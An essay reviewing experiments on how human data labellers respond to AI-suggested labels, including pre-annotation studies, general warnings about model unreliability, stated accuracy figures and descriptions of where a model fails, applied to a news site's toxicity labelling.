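The corrected keys were also somewhat worse. Berzak and colleagues asked a further annotator to choose between the versions wherever they differed, without knowing how each was made. These judges preferred the version made from scratch to the corrected Turbo output about 61–64% of the time. That preference rose to 74–85% when a reviewer had approved something only one of the parsers produced, but was slight or absent when both had produced it. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing people only the annotations on which several parsers agree, and having them do the rest from scratch. This would protect the quality of the annotations better than it would protect test scores, which errors the parsers share would still inflate.

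### Agreement and the themes that look common

When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's labels among the answer options, the five workers unanimously chose 38% of them, compared with 8% in the control group. A requester who judges quality by agreement would think the highlighted batch was the best. The problem dates back at least to the Penn Treebank, a large collection of grammatically annotated English text from the early 1990s. According to Berzak and colleagues, its annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags (noun, adjective and so on) when they worked from scratch, and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's tags.

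Copying can also change what researchers conclude from the labels. The New York conversations were meant to show why people did or didn't get vaccinated. Unaided workers found "Basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, fewer than any other personal motive. Workers who saw GPT-4's plain list found it in 19, as often as "Getting back to normal". A health department that read the second set of labels might decide to publish more statistics, even though the evidence for doing so depends largely on whether the workers saw GPT-4's suggestions.

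### Students who kept correcting the model

A study of German tweets seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), Beck, Lee and colleagues asked 21 university students to sort tweets into four categories: unrelated to the government's pandemic measures, neutral comment, support or opposition. Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven saw labels suggested by a small language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. For the other seven, the model also learned from each student's own labels during the second of two rounds.

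The students who saw the fixed model's labels accepted 73% of them in the first round and 72% in the second. They often corrected "comment" to "unrelated", for example when a tweet used "measures" in another sense. The acceptance rate didn't rise as they got used to the model, and retraining the model on the students' own labels didn't raise it either. The researchers concluded that the students "remained critical".

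Each round included 30 tweets from the expert set as a test. Students without suggestions got 71% of these right, while those with the fixed model's suggestions got 91%. But the model had trained on these tweets, so 97% of its suggestions for them were correct, compared with 68% for tweets that the researchers had held back from training. A student who copied every suggestion would have scored 97% on the test. The result shows that students follow good suggestions, but it is almost no evidence of how they treat bad ones, because only about two of the 60 test tweets had a wrong suggestion.

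Students rejected many suggestions on the other tweets, where the model made many more mistakes, but those tweets had no expert labels, so the number of wrong suggestions they accepted is unknown. Students with the fixed model's suggestions labelled 41.5% of tweets "comment" and 32.7% "unrelated", while those without suggestions labelled 34.6% and 40.1%. This difference would be expected if students accepted some of the model's mistaken "comment" labels, but with seven students in each group it may be due to chance. The researchers also removed one student who spent less than a second on each tweet and accepted almost every suggestion. That was sensible for the dataset, but it also removed the clearest case of copying from the study.

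#### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. The German students accepted about 73% of suggestions, within the 65–78% range for the average worker in the New York experiment, so the two groups may have followed the model about equally often. Schroeder and colleagues compared their workers with a control group and saw a large increase. Beck, Lee and colleagues looked mainly at whether acceptance rose over time, which would not reveal copying at a steady rate from the start.

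The New York task also left more room for suggestions to influence workers. Each German tweet got exactly one of four labels, so a student who thought it was "unrelated" had to reject "comment". A New York quote could have any number of labels, so a worker could add a plausible suggestion without removing another label. Subjectivity alone is a weaker explanation, because the German task was also hard to agree on. All four experts chose the same label for only a little over half of the tweets.

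Training probably explains little of the difference, because the students, much like the crowd workers, got written guidelines and no practice. But the students were volunteers from a social science course who knew what the research was for, so they may have been more willing to spend time on a correction.

The kind of mistake probably matters more. The German model labelled a tweet about Naomi Campbell travelling in a protective suit as a comment on government policy, and most readers would notice that. GPT-4's doubtful suggestions were usually themes that an annotator could defend. Obvious errors may also keep people alert. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, a study of grammatical annotation in an Alsatian dialect, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found that annotators adjusted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed. If so, the news site would be most at risk from a model that is nearly always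 right and whose rare errors look reasonable, as is true of many models it might use in 2026. Neither experiment varied the kind of error while keeping everything else the same, so this remains a guess.

### Trained annotators and experts

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that specialists might resist suggestions better than crowd workers. Earlier research on grammar gives this mixed support.

In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, Fort and Sagot (2010) had two annotators tag parts of speech in English newspaper sentences by hand, and later correct a program's tags for the same sentences. When the program was 96.4% accurate, the weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1%, and the more experienced annotator's stayed at about 98%. When the program was only 81.6% accurate, the experienced annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%, while the weaker annotator's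 still rose slightly. Each comparison used only 25 sentences. Fort and Sagot attribute the experienced annotator's new errors to lapses in concentration, and both annotators said they concentrated more when working from scratch.

The experienced annotator's mistakes were scattered when tagging by hand, but when working from the better program's tags, they also matched the program's typical errors, such as tagging a past participle as an adjective. Scattered mistakes tend to cancel out when several people vote or when a model trains on many labels, but errors that always go the same way don't. Fort and Sagot recommend telling annotators about the program's typical errors so that they can watch for them.

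With pre-annotation by the more accurate program, both annotators needed about 2.5 minutes for ten sentences, compared with 7.5 and 11.5 minutes from scratch. Most words have an obvious tag that takes time to type but little thought to check. But a worker interpreting a quote or a comment still has to read and think about it, which may be why suggestions saved no time in the New York experiment.

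Training didn't remove the effect in Berzak and colleagues' experiment either. The five annotators were linguistics students, or engineers with a linguistics minor, who had trained for two months and then worked on the same kind of text for five. They had to mark each word's annotation as approved or corrected, which should have made it harder to let mistakes pass. They also weren't told whether a parser or a person had produced the annotation, so trust in machines can't easily explain why they kept so much of the parsers' output.

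There is little evidence on experts who work with LLM suggestions. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) showed annotators ChatGPT's explanations of why an Instagram post might be a paid advertisement, and reported higher agreement and accuracy. Four of their eleven annotators were legal experts, but only two of those saw the explanations, too few to draw conclusions about experts. Agreement would also have risen if everyone had copied the same explanations. The main accuracy measure was how often annotators recognised posts that openly carried a tag such as "#ad", which is a poor test of judgement on disguised advertisements.

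As of October 2026, it is hard to find a direct replication of Schroeder and colleagues' experiment that uses experts. Newer work suggests that experts might be open to influence on texts they disagree about. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where LLMs mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time on texts where LLMs disagreed. An expert will probably reject a wrong label on a clear text, but has less reason to reject the model's label on a contested text, where another expert might well have chosen it.

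Those are often the texts on which a requester most wants an expert's opinion. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers used several LLMs' predictions to pick out contested texts, then asked experts to label them and explain their choices so that an LLM could revise the labelling rules. The researchers hid the predictions from the experts. The news site could do the same by sending its hardest comments to an experienced moderator without the AI's label.

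## Telling workers that the model is not entirely reliable

When workers do see the model's labels, the easiest precaution is to add a sentence to the instructions. Line 1 of the news site's sheet could read, "Each comment comes with a label from an AI model, which is not entirely reliable." Many chatbots carry a similar notice. A general warning like this doesn't state the model's accuracy or describe its typical errors.

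### How a general warning could work

The most obvious effect is on how accurate workers expect the model to be. Suppose a worker reads the council comment and is 85% sure that it is toxic, but the model's label is "not toxic". The worker believes that the model is right 95% of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to their own. The chance that the model is right about this comment is then:

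> 0.95 × 0.15 ÷ (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 77%

Suppose there are two possible labels, and a worker who disagrees with the model treats its label and their own judgement as independent evidence. They will override the model whenever they are more confident in their own answer than in the model generally. If a warning lowers their estimate of the model's accuracy from 95% to 80%, it changes their decision only on comments where they are between 80% and 95% sure. For example, a worker who is 85% sure would keep the model's label without the warning, but with it would put the chance that the model is right at 41% and change the label. A worker who is 99% sure would override the model either way, and one who is 60% sure would keep its label either way.

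A warning also gives workers permission to disagree with the model. Munir and colleagues describe workers who guess what the requester wants because they fear losing pay. A requester who admits that the model is unreliable presumably expects some of its labels to change. Experiments may underestimate this effect because they often pay a bonus for correct answers, which leaves participants little reason to fear disagreeing.

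Finally, the warning suggests that the requester wants workers to check the model's predictions. Workers who would have only glanced at the comment may read it carefully, which can help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Lower expectations and permission to disagree only make workers more willing to reject predictions, whether right or wrong.

The warning is the same for every comment, so it doesn't show whether a particular "not toxic" label is wrong. A worker who takes it seriously still has to find the errors alone. Doubt also doesn't always lead to checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle false output from AI systems, distinguishes between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. It cites an experiment in which information about sources made people more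 sceptical of AI in general but didn't reduce the influence of specific false claims.

### The nearest tests in labelling tasks

As of October 2026, no published experiment seems to have varied the phrase "not entirely reliable", or a close equivalent, in instructions for data labelling. The closest tests are psychology experiments in which people sorted images with an AI's label on the screen.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports experiments in which participants played clinicians and diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. An AI's label, "positive" or "negative", appeared above each of the first 60 pictures. The AI mislabelled every picture with 40% dark and 60% light cells and labelled the rest correctly.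 Participants then sorted another 25 pictures without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up its error.

In one experiment, 100 people got a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased, and 98 got no warning. Those who got the warning were less likely to keep making the AI's error after the AI was removed. Whether the AI's errors were false alarms or missed cases made no significant difference. In a further experiment, the warning again gave some protection, but people who had the AI's help still made more errors than people who had sorted the pictures without the AI.

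These pictures were easy. Participants had to pass a practice round before they could start, and anyone who looked carefully could see that the AI was wrong. The missed sarcasm on the news site is also a systematic error, but labellers can't always tell whether a sarcastic comment is toxic, even on a second look.

Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, used harder images and found no benefit. They ran four small experiments with 131 people in total. Participants either sorted geometric shapes by rules they had to work out from examples, or decided whether pictures were photographs or AI-generated. They sorted 216 images alone, and on a later day sorted 216 with labels from a supposed AI. The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 45%, then recovered.

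The researchers told all participants that the AI performed well but could make errors. They also told some participants that human intuition is a useful guide to these errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Told only that errors may occur | Also told to stay cautious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the AI's label when it was wrong | 46.0% | 44.2% |
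| Gave the AI's label when it was right | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| Switched to a wrong label after disagreeing earlier | 34.8% | 34.3% |
| Switched to a right label after disagreeing earlier | 74.0% | 74.4% |

The two groups behaved almost identically. On a measure that adjusts for how well each person had done alone, the cautious group gained slightly less from correct labels, and any protection against wrong ones was too small to distinguish from chance. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit the researchers expected.

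This result contradicts Vicente and Matute's less directly than it seems to, because their comparison group read nothing about errors, whereas everyone in Peters and Scharlau's experiments knew that the AI could be wrong. Perhaps the first mention of errors has some effect and further urging adds little. The difficulty of the images may also matter, since a warning to check does little to help people who can't tell what they are looking for.

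### A disclaimer on an LLM's advice

The most detailed test of a disclaimer comes from Bo and colleagues, who gave 400 crowd workers advice from GPT-4o. Each worker answered two difficult logical-reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, each with five options, and estimated the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another from photographs. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice, and could earn a bonus both times. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

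The control group saw GPT-4o's recommendation and its reasoning. For the other groups, the researchers changed the advice in one of three ways:

- The disclaimer group saw an extra sentence at the end of all advice. It began "Remember to verify this information" and added that the LLM might not know the full context.
- Uncertainty highlighting coloured the words that GPT-4o had generated with low probability, in red or pink.
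- The implicit answer left out the recommendation. On the logic questions, GPT-4o argued for an option without naming it. On the jars, the advice stopped before the final calculation.

As before, RLR is how often people followed right advice, RSR is how often they resisted wrong advice, and ARR is the appropriate reliance ratio. For the jars, Bo and colleagues calculated each measure under three definitions of following. They counted advice as right if it was better than the person's own first estimate and wrong if it was worse. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the control group.

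| Task and measure | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic, RLR | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Logic, RSR | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.62* | 0.63* |
| Logic, ARR | 1.17 | 1.62* | 1.35 | 1.54 |
| Jars, any move towards the advice, RLR | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.67* |
| Jars, any move, RSR | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.43* |
| Jars, any move, ARR | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.18 |
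| Jars, more than halfway, RLR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Jars, more than halfway, RSR | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.55* |
| Jars, more than halfway, ARR | 1.32 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.01 |
| Jars, almost all the way, RLR | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.30* | 0.34 |
| Jars, almost all the way, RSR | 0.68 | 0.79* | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Jars, almost all the way, ARR | 1.45 | 1.91 | 1.34 | 1.03 |

(For the implicit answer's fall in RLR from 0.80 to 0.45, the paper gives a *p*-value of .17, which is oddly high for so large a drop.)

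On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. They seem to have become better at telling the two apart, not just warier, since *d′* rose from about 0.26 to 0.70 while the threshold hardly moved. Highlighting and the implicit answer also helped people resist wrong advice, but both came with a non-significant drop in how much of the right advice people followed.

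On the jars, none of the three changes significantly improved the ratio. The disclaimer made people move a smaller share of the way towards the advice on average, whether or not it was good. The implicit answer nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer, and many seem to have decided that the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

#### How much the logic result can bear

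The disclaimer's success on the logic questions is the best evidence that a general warning can improve reliance. But each participant answered only two questions per task, and everyone got the same two, so the result might not hold for other logic questions, let alone for comments on a news site.

The asterisk also makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The ratio's *p*-value is .04, but neither of the two rates behind it changed significantly. The tests appear to be one-sided, because two equal rates of 0.80 get a *p*-value of .5, where a two-sided test would give about 1. A two-sided test of the disclaimer's ratio would therefore give about .08. The researchers also tested this ratio 12 times, across three changes to the advice and four ways of scoring it, so one result at this level could easily be due to chance.

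The disclaimer also did not lead to significantly more correct answers. Across all groups, people got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% after the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's. The disclaimer group became better at judging its own decisions in one respect, since following the advice raised people's confidence less when the advice was wrong.

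If the effect is real, it may have appeared only in the logic task because a person told to verify a logical argument can reread the question and look for the flaw, whereas most of the beans in a photograph of a jar are out of sight. Bo and colleagues suggest instead that on the logic questions the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt habitual reliance, while the advice on the jars was longer and harder to work through. Under either explanation, the council comment is more like the logic questions, because a worker can reread it and notice the toddler.

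### Warnings that people ignored or took as a good sign

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a warning that many people know from ChatGPT itself. They asked 186 fourth-year medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three written cases. After each answer, the students read an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the other diagnosis. One randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice telling them that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

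The notice made no detectable difference. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without it and 15.9% with it. The weight of advice was 0.15, about half the average in earlier research on advice-taking. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust much further.

That explanation is reasonable, but it also makes the trial less informative for a requester whose workers copy a lot. In Bo and colleagues' control group, people followed 56% of the wrong advice on logic questions, which leaves far more room for improvement. The trial was also too small to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the notice could have reduced the 15.3% to roughly 8% or doubled it to roughly 32%. The researchers also wrote every case to fit both diagnoses, so a student who checked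 carefully would not have found a mistake.

The notice may have made students more likely to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice did so, compared with 51% of the others, but the difference just missed statistical significance. It would fit the idea that a warning makes people feel allowed to disagree, even if it doesn't change how often they do.

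A warning might also increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short advisory texts about finance, medicine and AI. Each text had either no disclaimer or one in small print at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5 overall. In written comments, some participants took the AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

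This is a good reason to suspect a backfire effect, but it is poor evidence for one because Todkar measured what people reported, not what they did. Those reports are probably not very accurate. When participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, those who saw no disclaimer gave an average of 3.12 out of 5, and those who saw the bold disclaimer gave 3.40. The differences between the formats were not significant.

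The risk may also be smaller on a labelling sheet, because line 1 comes from the news site and not from the model. A chatbot that admits its own errors can sound modest, but a worker reading line 1 might credit the site for its candour and has less reason to think better of the model.

Other research on warnings also has mixed results. *But it sounded confident*, a study of AI-generated medical advice, found that the effect of disclaimers on people's willingness to seek a second opinion varied by scenario. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt and have the weakest and most mixed effects. The review includes Bo and colleagues' experiment and the medical students' trial, so it doesn't add independent evidence on those two warnings.

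The experiments suggest that a general warning helps when it tells people something they hadn't considered and they can check for errors. Vicente and Matute's participants may not have expected errors, and could see them once they looked. Peters and Scharlau's participants all knew about the errors, and the medical students had no definite errors to find. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and this explanation was fitted to the results afterwards. It also only partly fits Bo and colleagues' participants. About 70% of them used AI chatbots at least monthly and had presumably seen such warnings before, so the reminder to verify may have mattered more to them than the news that an LLM can be wrong.

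### Objections to general warnings

#### Workers stop noticing them

People respond less and less to a signal they encounter repeatedly, an effect known as habituation. Bo and colleagues, who call it alarm fatigue, expect a fixed disclaimer to work best on new users and in short sessions. This suggests that it would work less well on a labeller who sees the same sentence above 500 comments.

There is very little direct evidence on how fast this happens with AI warnings. Bo and colleagues' participants saw the disclaimer on only four questions, and the medical students answered only three cases. In Todkar's study, the banner scored lowest among the AI texts, and Todkar suggests that people overlook banners they have seen too often. But the banner scored 3.11, against 3.12 for no disclaimer, and the study didn't vary how often people had seen a banner.

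The longer experiments give some reason to think that a warning can keep working. Vicente and Matute's general warning still made a difference after 60 pictures with the AI. In another of their experiments, people who had read at the start that some of the AI's recommendations were wrong made its error at a fairly steady rate, while those who had read nothing followed it more over time. Habituation also can't explain why Peters and Scharlau's instruction failed, because the groups performed equally well in the first third of the session, before anyone could have got used to it.

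Bo and colleagues suggest varying the warning or showing it only where errors are especially common. The second option also gives workers information about the comment in front of them, but it requires the site to know where its model fails. A site that keeps a fixed warning can check whether the effect wears off by mixing comments with known labels throughout the batch and comparing undercorrection in the first hundred comments with that in the last hundred. A pilot of 40 comments per worker is too short for this and will probably make the warning look more effective than it is.

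#### "Not entirely reliable" could mean almost anything

"Not entirely reliable" could describe a model that is right 99% of the time or one that is right 60% of the time. Under the rule that workers override the model when they are surer of their own answer than of the model's, these two readings lead to very different labels. If the model is right 90% of the time but a worker assumes 60%, the worker will override it on any comment where they are more than 60% sure. Provided the worker's confidence is well founded, this makes the labels worse whenever that confidence is between 60% and 90%.

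The same warning can also correct one worker and mislead another. If the model is right 90% of the time, a worker who thought it was perfect may lower their estimate to 90%, but one who already expected 90% may drop to 75%.

A vague warning is often all that a requester can honestly give. A site that has just switched to a new model may not know the model's accuracy on reader comments, and a precise figure from the developer's tests could be wrong for sarcastic comments about councils. A vague warning also stays true when the model is updated. These are good reasons to use one for the first batch, but they are weaker once the site has enough checked labels to estimate the accuracy.

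#### Workers may reject labels that are right

A worker may take the warning as a hint that the requester expects changes, and may worry about looking lazy if they make none. Some of the extra corrections will then be mistakes. This over-correction does the most harm when the model is good.

Peters and Scharlau's instruction reduced acceptance of wrong labels by 1.8 percentage points and acceptance of right ones by 0.7. Differences this small may be chance, but if they were real and the news site saw the same, the instruction would do more harm than good. If the model labelled 900 of 1,000 comments correctly, workers would catch about 2 more errors but reject about 6 more correct labels.

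A disclaimer doesn't always cause over-correction. On Bo and colleagues' logic questions, people followed right advice slightly more often when they saw the disclaimer. It told them to verify the advice, which can lead people to keep an answer as well as to change it. A sentence that only criticises the model gives people a reason to reject its labels but no way to choose which ones. Telling people to check isn't a complete remedy, though, because the notice shown to the medical students also told them to check.

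### A warning that worked on a model

Many projects now use an LLM to grade or classify text in place of a person, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. These judges can be anchored too. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier verdict in the prompt affects a new one, and whether a warning reduces this effect.

In one test, GPT-4.1 sorted 219 items into three categories. The items came from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules, and each had a label from people. Without any earlier label in the prompt, GPT-4.1 was right on 76.3% of the items. When the researchers added a wrong label, presented as an earlier result, accuracy fell to 68.5%. They then told GPT-4.1 to judge only by the criteria and to disregard earlier scores and similar records. With that warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or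 not the wrong label was in the prompt. Of the items GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without an earlier label, 10.2% flipped to the wrong label without the warning and 4.3% with it.

The same warning didn't help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. Including low earlier scores in the prompt reduced its average score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore don't recommend the warning in general, and advise leaving earlier verdicts out of the prompt where possible.

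We should not expect the same classification result from human labellers. Every earlier label in that test was wrong, so disregarding it could only help. On the news site most labels are right, so a worker who disregarded them all would lose the benefit of the model. The instruction also told GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier label altogether, which is different from saying that the model is unreliable. Finally, GPT-4.1 processed the instruction afresh with every prompt, whereas a person reads line 1 once, gets tired, and may be thinking about how much the next comment pays.

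The result is more directly useful to a site that has a second LLM check the first one's labels. That site should test the warning on its own comments or keep the first label out of the second model's prompt.

### Rewriting line 1

The version at the start of this section, "an AI model, which is not entirely reliable", describes the model and leaves workers to decide what follows from that. The site could write instead:

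> 1. Each comment comes with a label from an AI model. Most of these labels are right, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones look no different. Read the whole comment before you keep its label or change it.

"Most of these labels are right" is meant to limit over-correction, and the site should include it only after checking a sample. The statement that wrong labels look no different is for workers who expect mistakes to stand out. The last sentence includes an instruction to read because that is the part of a warning most likely to help workers tell right labels from wrong ones. It mentions keeping a label before changing it so that workers don't think they are expected to make changes.

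This wording is untested, so the site should pilot the whole line against the original line 1.

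## Stating the model's accuracy and showing where it fails

"Most of these labels are right" leaves workers to guess how many "most" is. If the news site tells workers that the model is right on 90% of comments, they all start with the same expectation and can check it against the labels they see. A model that is 90% accurate makes eight or more mistakes in only about 4% of batches of 40 comments, so a worker who finds eight has good reason to doubt the figure. Workers can't test "not entirely reliable" this way, because almost any number of mistakes would fit it.

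### A claimed accuracy of 50%

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of telling people a model's accuracy on a task that people find very hard, distinguishing genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half genuine and half made up by crowd workers. A simple classifier trained on 80% of the reviews was right on 87% of the other 320. Crowd workers then judged those 320 reviews. Each condition had 80 workers, who each judged 20 reviews and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

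| What workers saw | Workers' accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The review | 51.1% |
| The review and the model's label | 61.9% |
| The same, with the words that mattered most to the model highlighted | 72.5% |
| The review, the model's label and a stated accuracy of about 87% | 74.6% |

Telling workers the model's accuracy improved their results by almost 13 points, mainly because they followed the model more often. They chose its label about as often as the workers who saw highlighted words, who chose it 78.7% of the time. A worker who accepted a random 79% of the labels and reversed the rest would have been right on about 71% of the reviews. In *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, Schoeffer and colleagues make the general point that following an AI more often can raise accuracy even if people are no better at telling its right recommendations from its wrong ones.

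Lai and Tan then told other workers that the same model was about 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. They only wanted to see how people would react, and they advise against giving false figures in practice. Workers followed the model slightly less as the figure fell, but even those who read "50%" followed it more than workers who had read no figure.

A coin toss between two labels is right 50% of the time, so a worker who believes the figure should give the model's label no weight. A worker who was 85% sure that the council comment is toxic should still be 85% sure after seeing the model's "not toxic" label. Workers who read no figure presumably assumed that the model was better than a coin toss, so "50%" should have made people follow it less. (With 20 labels to choose from, guessing would be right only 5% of the time, and a model with 50% accuracy would be very useful.) The mistake helped in this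 experiment because the figure was false and the model was good.

Lai and Tan link the result to research on numeracy, which has found that even doctors struggle to act on numbers. But people may also respond to extra detail of any kind. When Lai and Tan highlighted words at random, workers followed the model 73.4% of the time, significantly more than when they saw only its label. In *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), 95 people estimated apartment rents before and after seeing a model's estimate, and they agreed with the model more if they also saw a graph of its uncertainty. This was true even when the graph had two peaks and showed the model's own estimate as one of the less likely rents. With only about 19 people per group, the experiment can't show much about differences between the graphs. Still, it fits the idea that figures and graphs make a model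 look well tested, whatever their content.

Restating the figure as a frequency removed most of the effect. Some workers read that the model was 50% accurate and therefore right 5 times out of 10. They followed the model about 10% less than workers who read only the percentage, and did not differ significantly from those who read no figure. Perhaps "5 out of 10" makes people think of the five wrong labels, while "50%" can look like a pass mark. However, Lai and Tan added the frequency to the percentage, so these workers also read the figure twice. They also tested frequencies only for accuracies of 50% and 60%. For a model that is right nine times out of ten, a frequency might make no difference, or it might discourage workers from following the model when they should.

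### When workers compare the figure with what they see

Workers judge a model by their own experience of it as well as by its stated accuracy. In a series of large randomised experiments for *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach measured how often people changed their predictions to match a model's and how much they said they trusted it. According to the summary by Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues in *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), people reported more trust in a model with a high stated accuracy, but the effect shrank once they saw it do worse in practice. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) reports, from earlier research, that stating a system's accuracy increases reliance less than letting people see its correct recommendations. An exaggerated figure would therefore probably lose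 much of its influence as workers notice errors.

But the news site's workers never learn the right answers, so they only see how often the model disagrees with them. Suppose a worker is right on 80% of comments and the model on 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 comments in 100, and the worker will be wrong on 18 of those. A worker who is confident in their own judgement will conclude that the model is right only 74% of the time and that the site has exaggerated its accuracy.

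According to *To Err Is AI!* (2024), Lu and Yin found that when people don't know a system's accuracy, their reliance on it depends on how often it agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. A true accuracy figure from the site could help correct a poor impression of the model that comes from the worker's own mistakes.

Workers can also overestimate a model's accuracy if its errors are hard to spot. Papenmeier and colleagues invented three classifiers that sorted sentences about laptops and jackets by topic. All three were 73% accurate, but one made its mistakes on easy sentences, one on difficult sentences, and one on sentences that were impossible to classify. In an experiment with 225 people, a classifier seemed more accurate when the sentences it got wrong were harder. Workers will probably also overestimate the accuracy of a model that misses sarcasm, because a worker who misses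 the sarcasm too won't notice the error.

He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, tried to make a model's accuracy figure easier to understand. People judged loan applications before and after seeing an AI's advice. Some also saw the system's stated accuracy, with or without an analogy to explain it. But even someone who fully understands the figure doesn't know which labels are wrong.

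#### Newer tests with language models

All of these experiments used older classifiers, simple statistical models or simulated systems. An LLM can also generate an argument for its label, which may influence a worker more than an accuracy percentage in the instructions. As of October 2026, experiments that vary the stated accuracy of an LLM in a labelling task are hard to find. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarises earlier findings that accuracy information can increase reliance on AI systems, and that conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance on LLMs. The second finding conflicts with McGrath and colleagues' result, possibly because a sentence expressing doubt is easier to understand than a probability curve.

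*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest. In its experiment with visual reasoning puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time alone and 53.5–60.5% of the time with an AI's answer. When people also read an LLM's explanations, they agreed with 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. When they saw the predicted probabilities instead, they agreed with 75.8% of the right answers and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the types of support, so these differences are only suggestive. If they are real, the probabilities would produce more correct answers than the explanations only when the AI is right on fewer than about 72% of the items. Unlike a stated accuracy, the probabilities also varied from puzzle to puzzle.

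### Why an overall figure can't pick out the errors

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. They will be right every time if they reject exactly the wrong recommendations, but only a third of the time if they reject only right ones. Workers who know a model's overall accuracy can judge roughly how often to reject its label, but not on which comments.

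More specific figures can do better. In the earlier example, the site has 1,000 comments, 200 of them toxic, and the model flags 100 of the toxic comments and nothing else. Its accuracy is 90%, which sounds better than it is because a program that labelled every comment "not toxic" would reach 80%. All of the model's errors are among the 900 comments it labelled "not toxic". Suppose that 150 of those 900 are sarcastic, and 60 of the 150 are toxic.

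| The model's label | Comments | Share of labels that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Toxic" | 100 | 100% |
| "Not toxic", sarcastic comment | 150 | 60% |
| "Not toxic", other comment | 750 | 95% |
| All labels | 1,000 | 90% |

Suppose a worker is 75% sure that a comment labelled "not toxic" is toxic, and overrides the model only when surer of their own answer than of the model's. If they know only the 90% figure, they will always keep the label. If they also know the breakdown, they will change the label when the comment is sarcastic and keep it otherwise. They are no better at reading comments, but they now reject labels where errors are common and accept them where errors are rare. The breakdown therefore improves discrimination, while the overall figure only moves the acceptance threshold.

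### Descriptions of where a model fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested descriptions of an AI's weak spots on 225 crowd workers. Each worker labelled 30 items in one of three tasks, which were spotting fake hotel reviews, sorting satellite images and identifying birds. They worked alone, with a simulated AI, or with the same AI and the descriptions.

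The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, but on only 2 of 5 items in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in the other. In the review task, the difficult groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Workers who got descriptions saw a sentence beside each difficult item, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Everyone who had the AI's help also read that it was 90% accurate overall, although its accuracy on the 30 items was 73%.

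The descriptions worked best on two species of woodpecker that the AI often confused. Workers who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than workers who had no AI. Workers who also read the description did better than those who saw only the answer.

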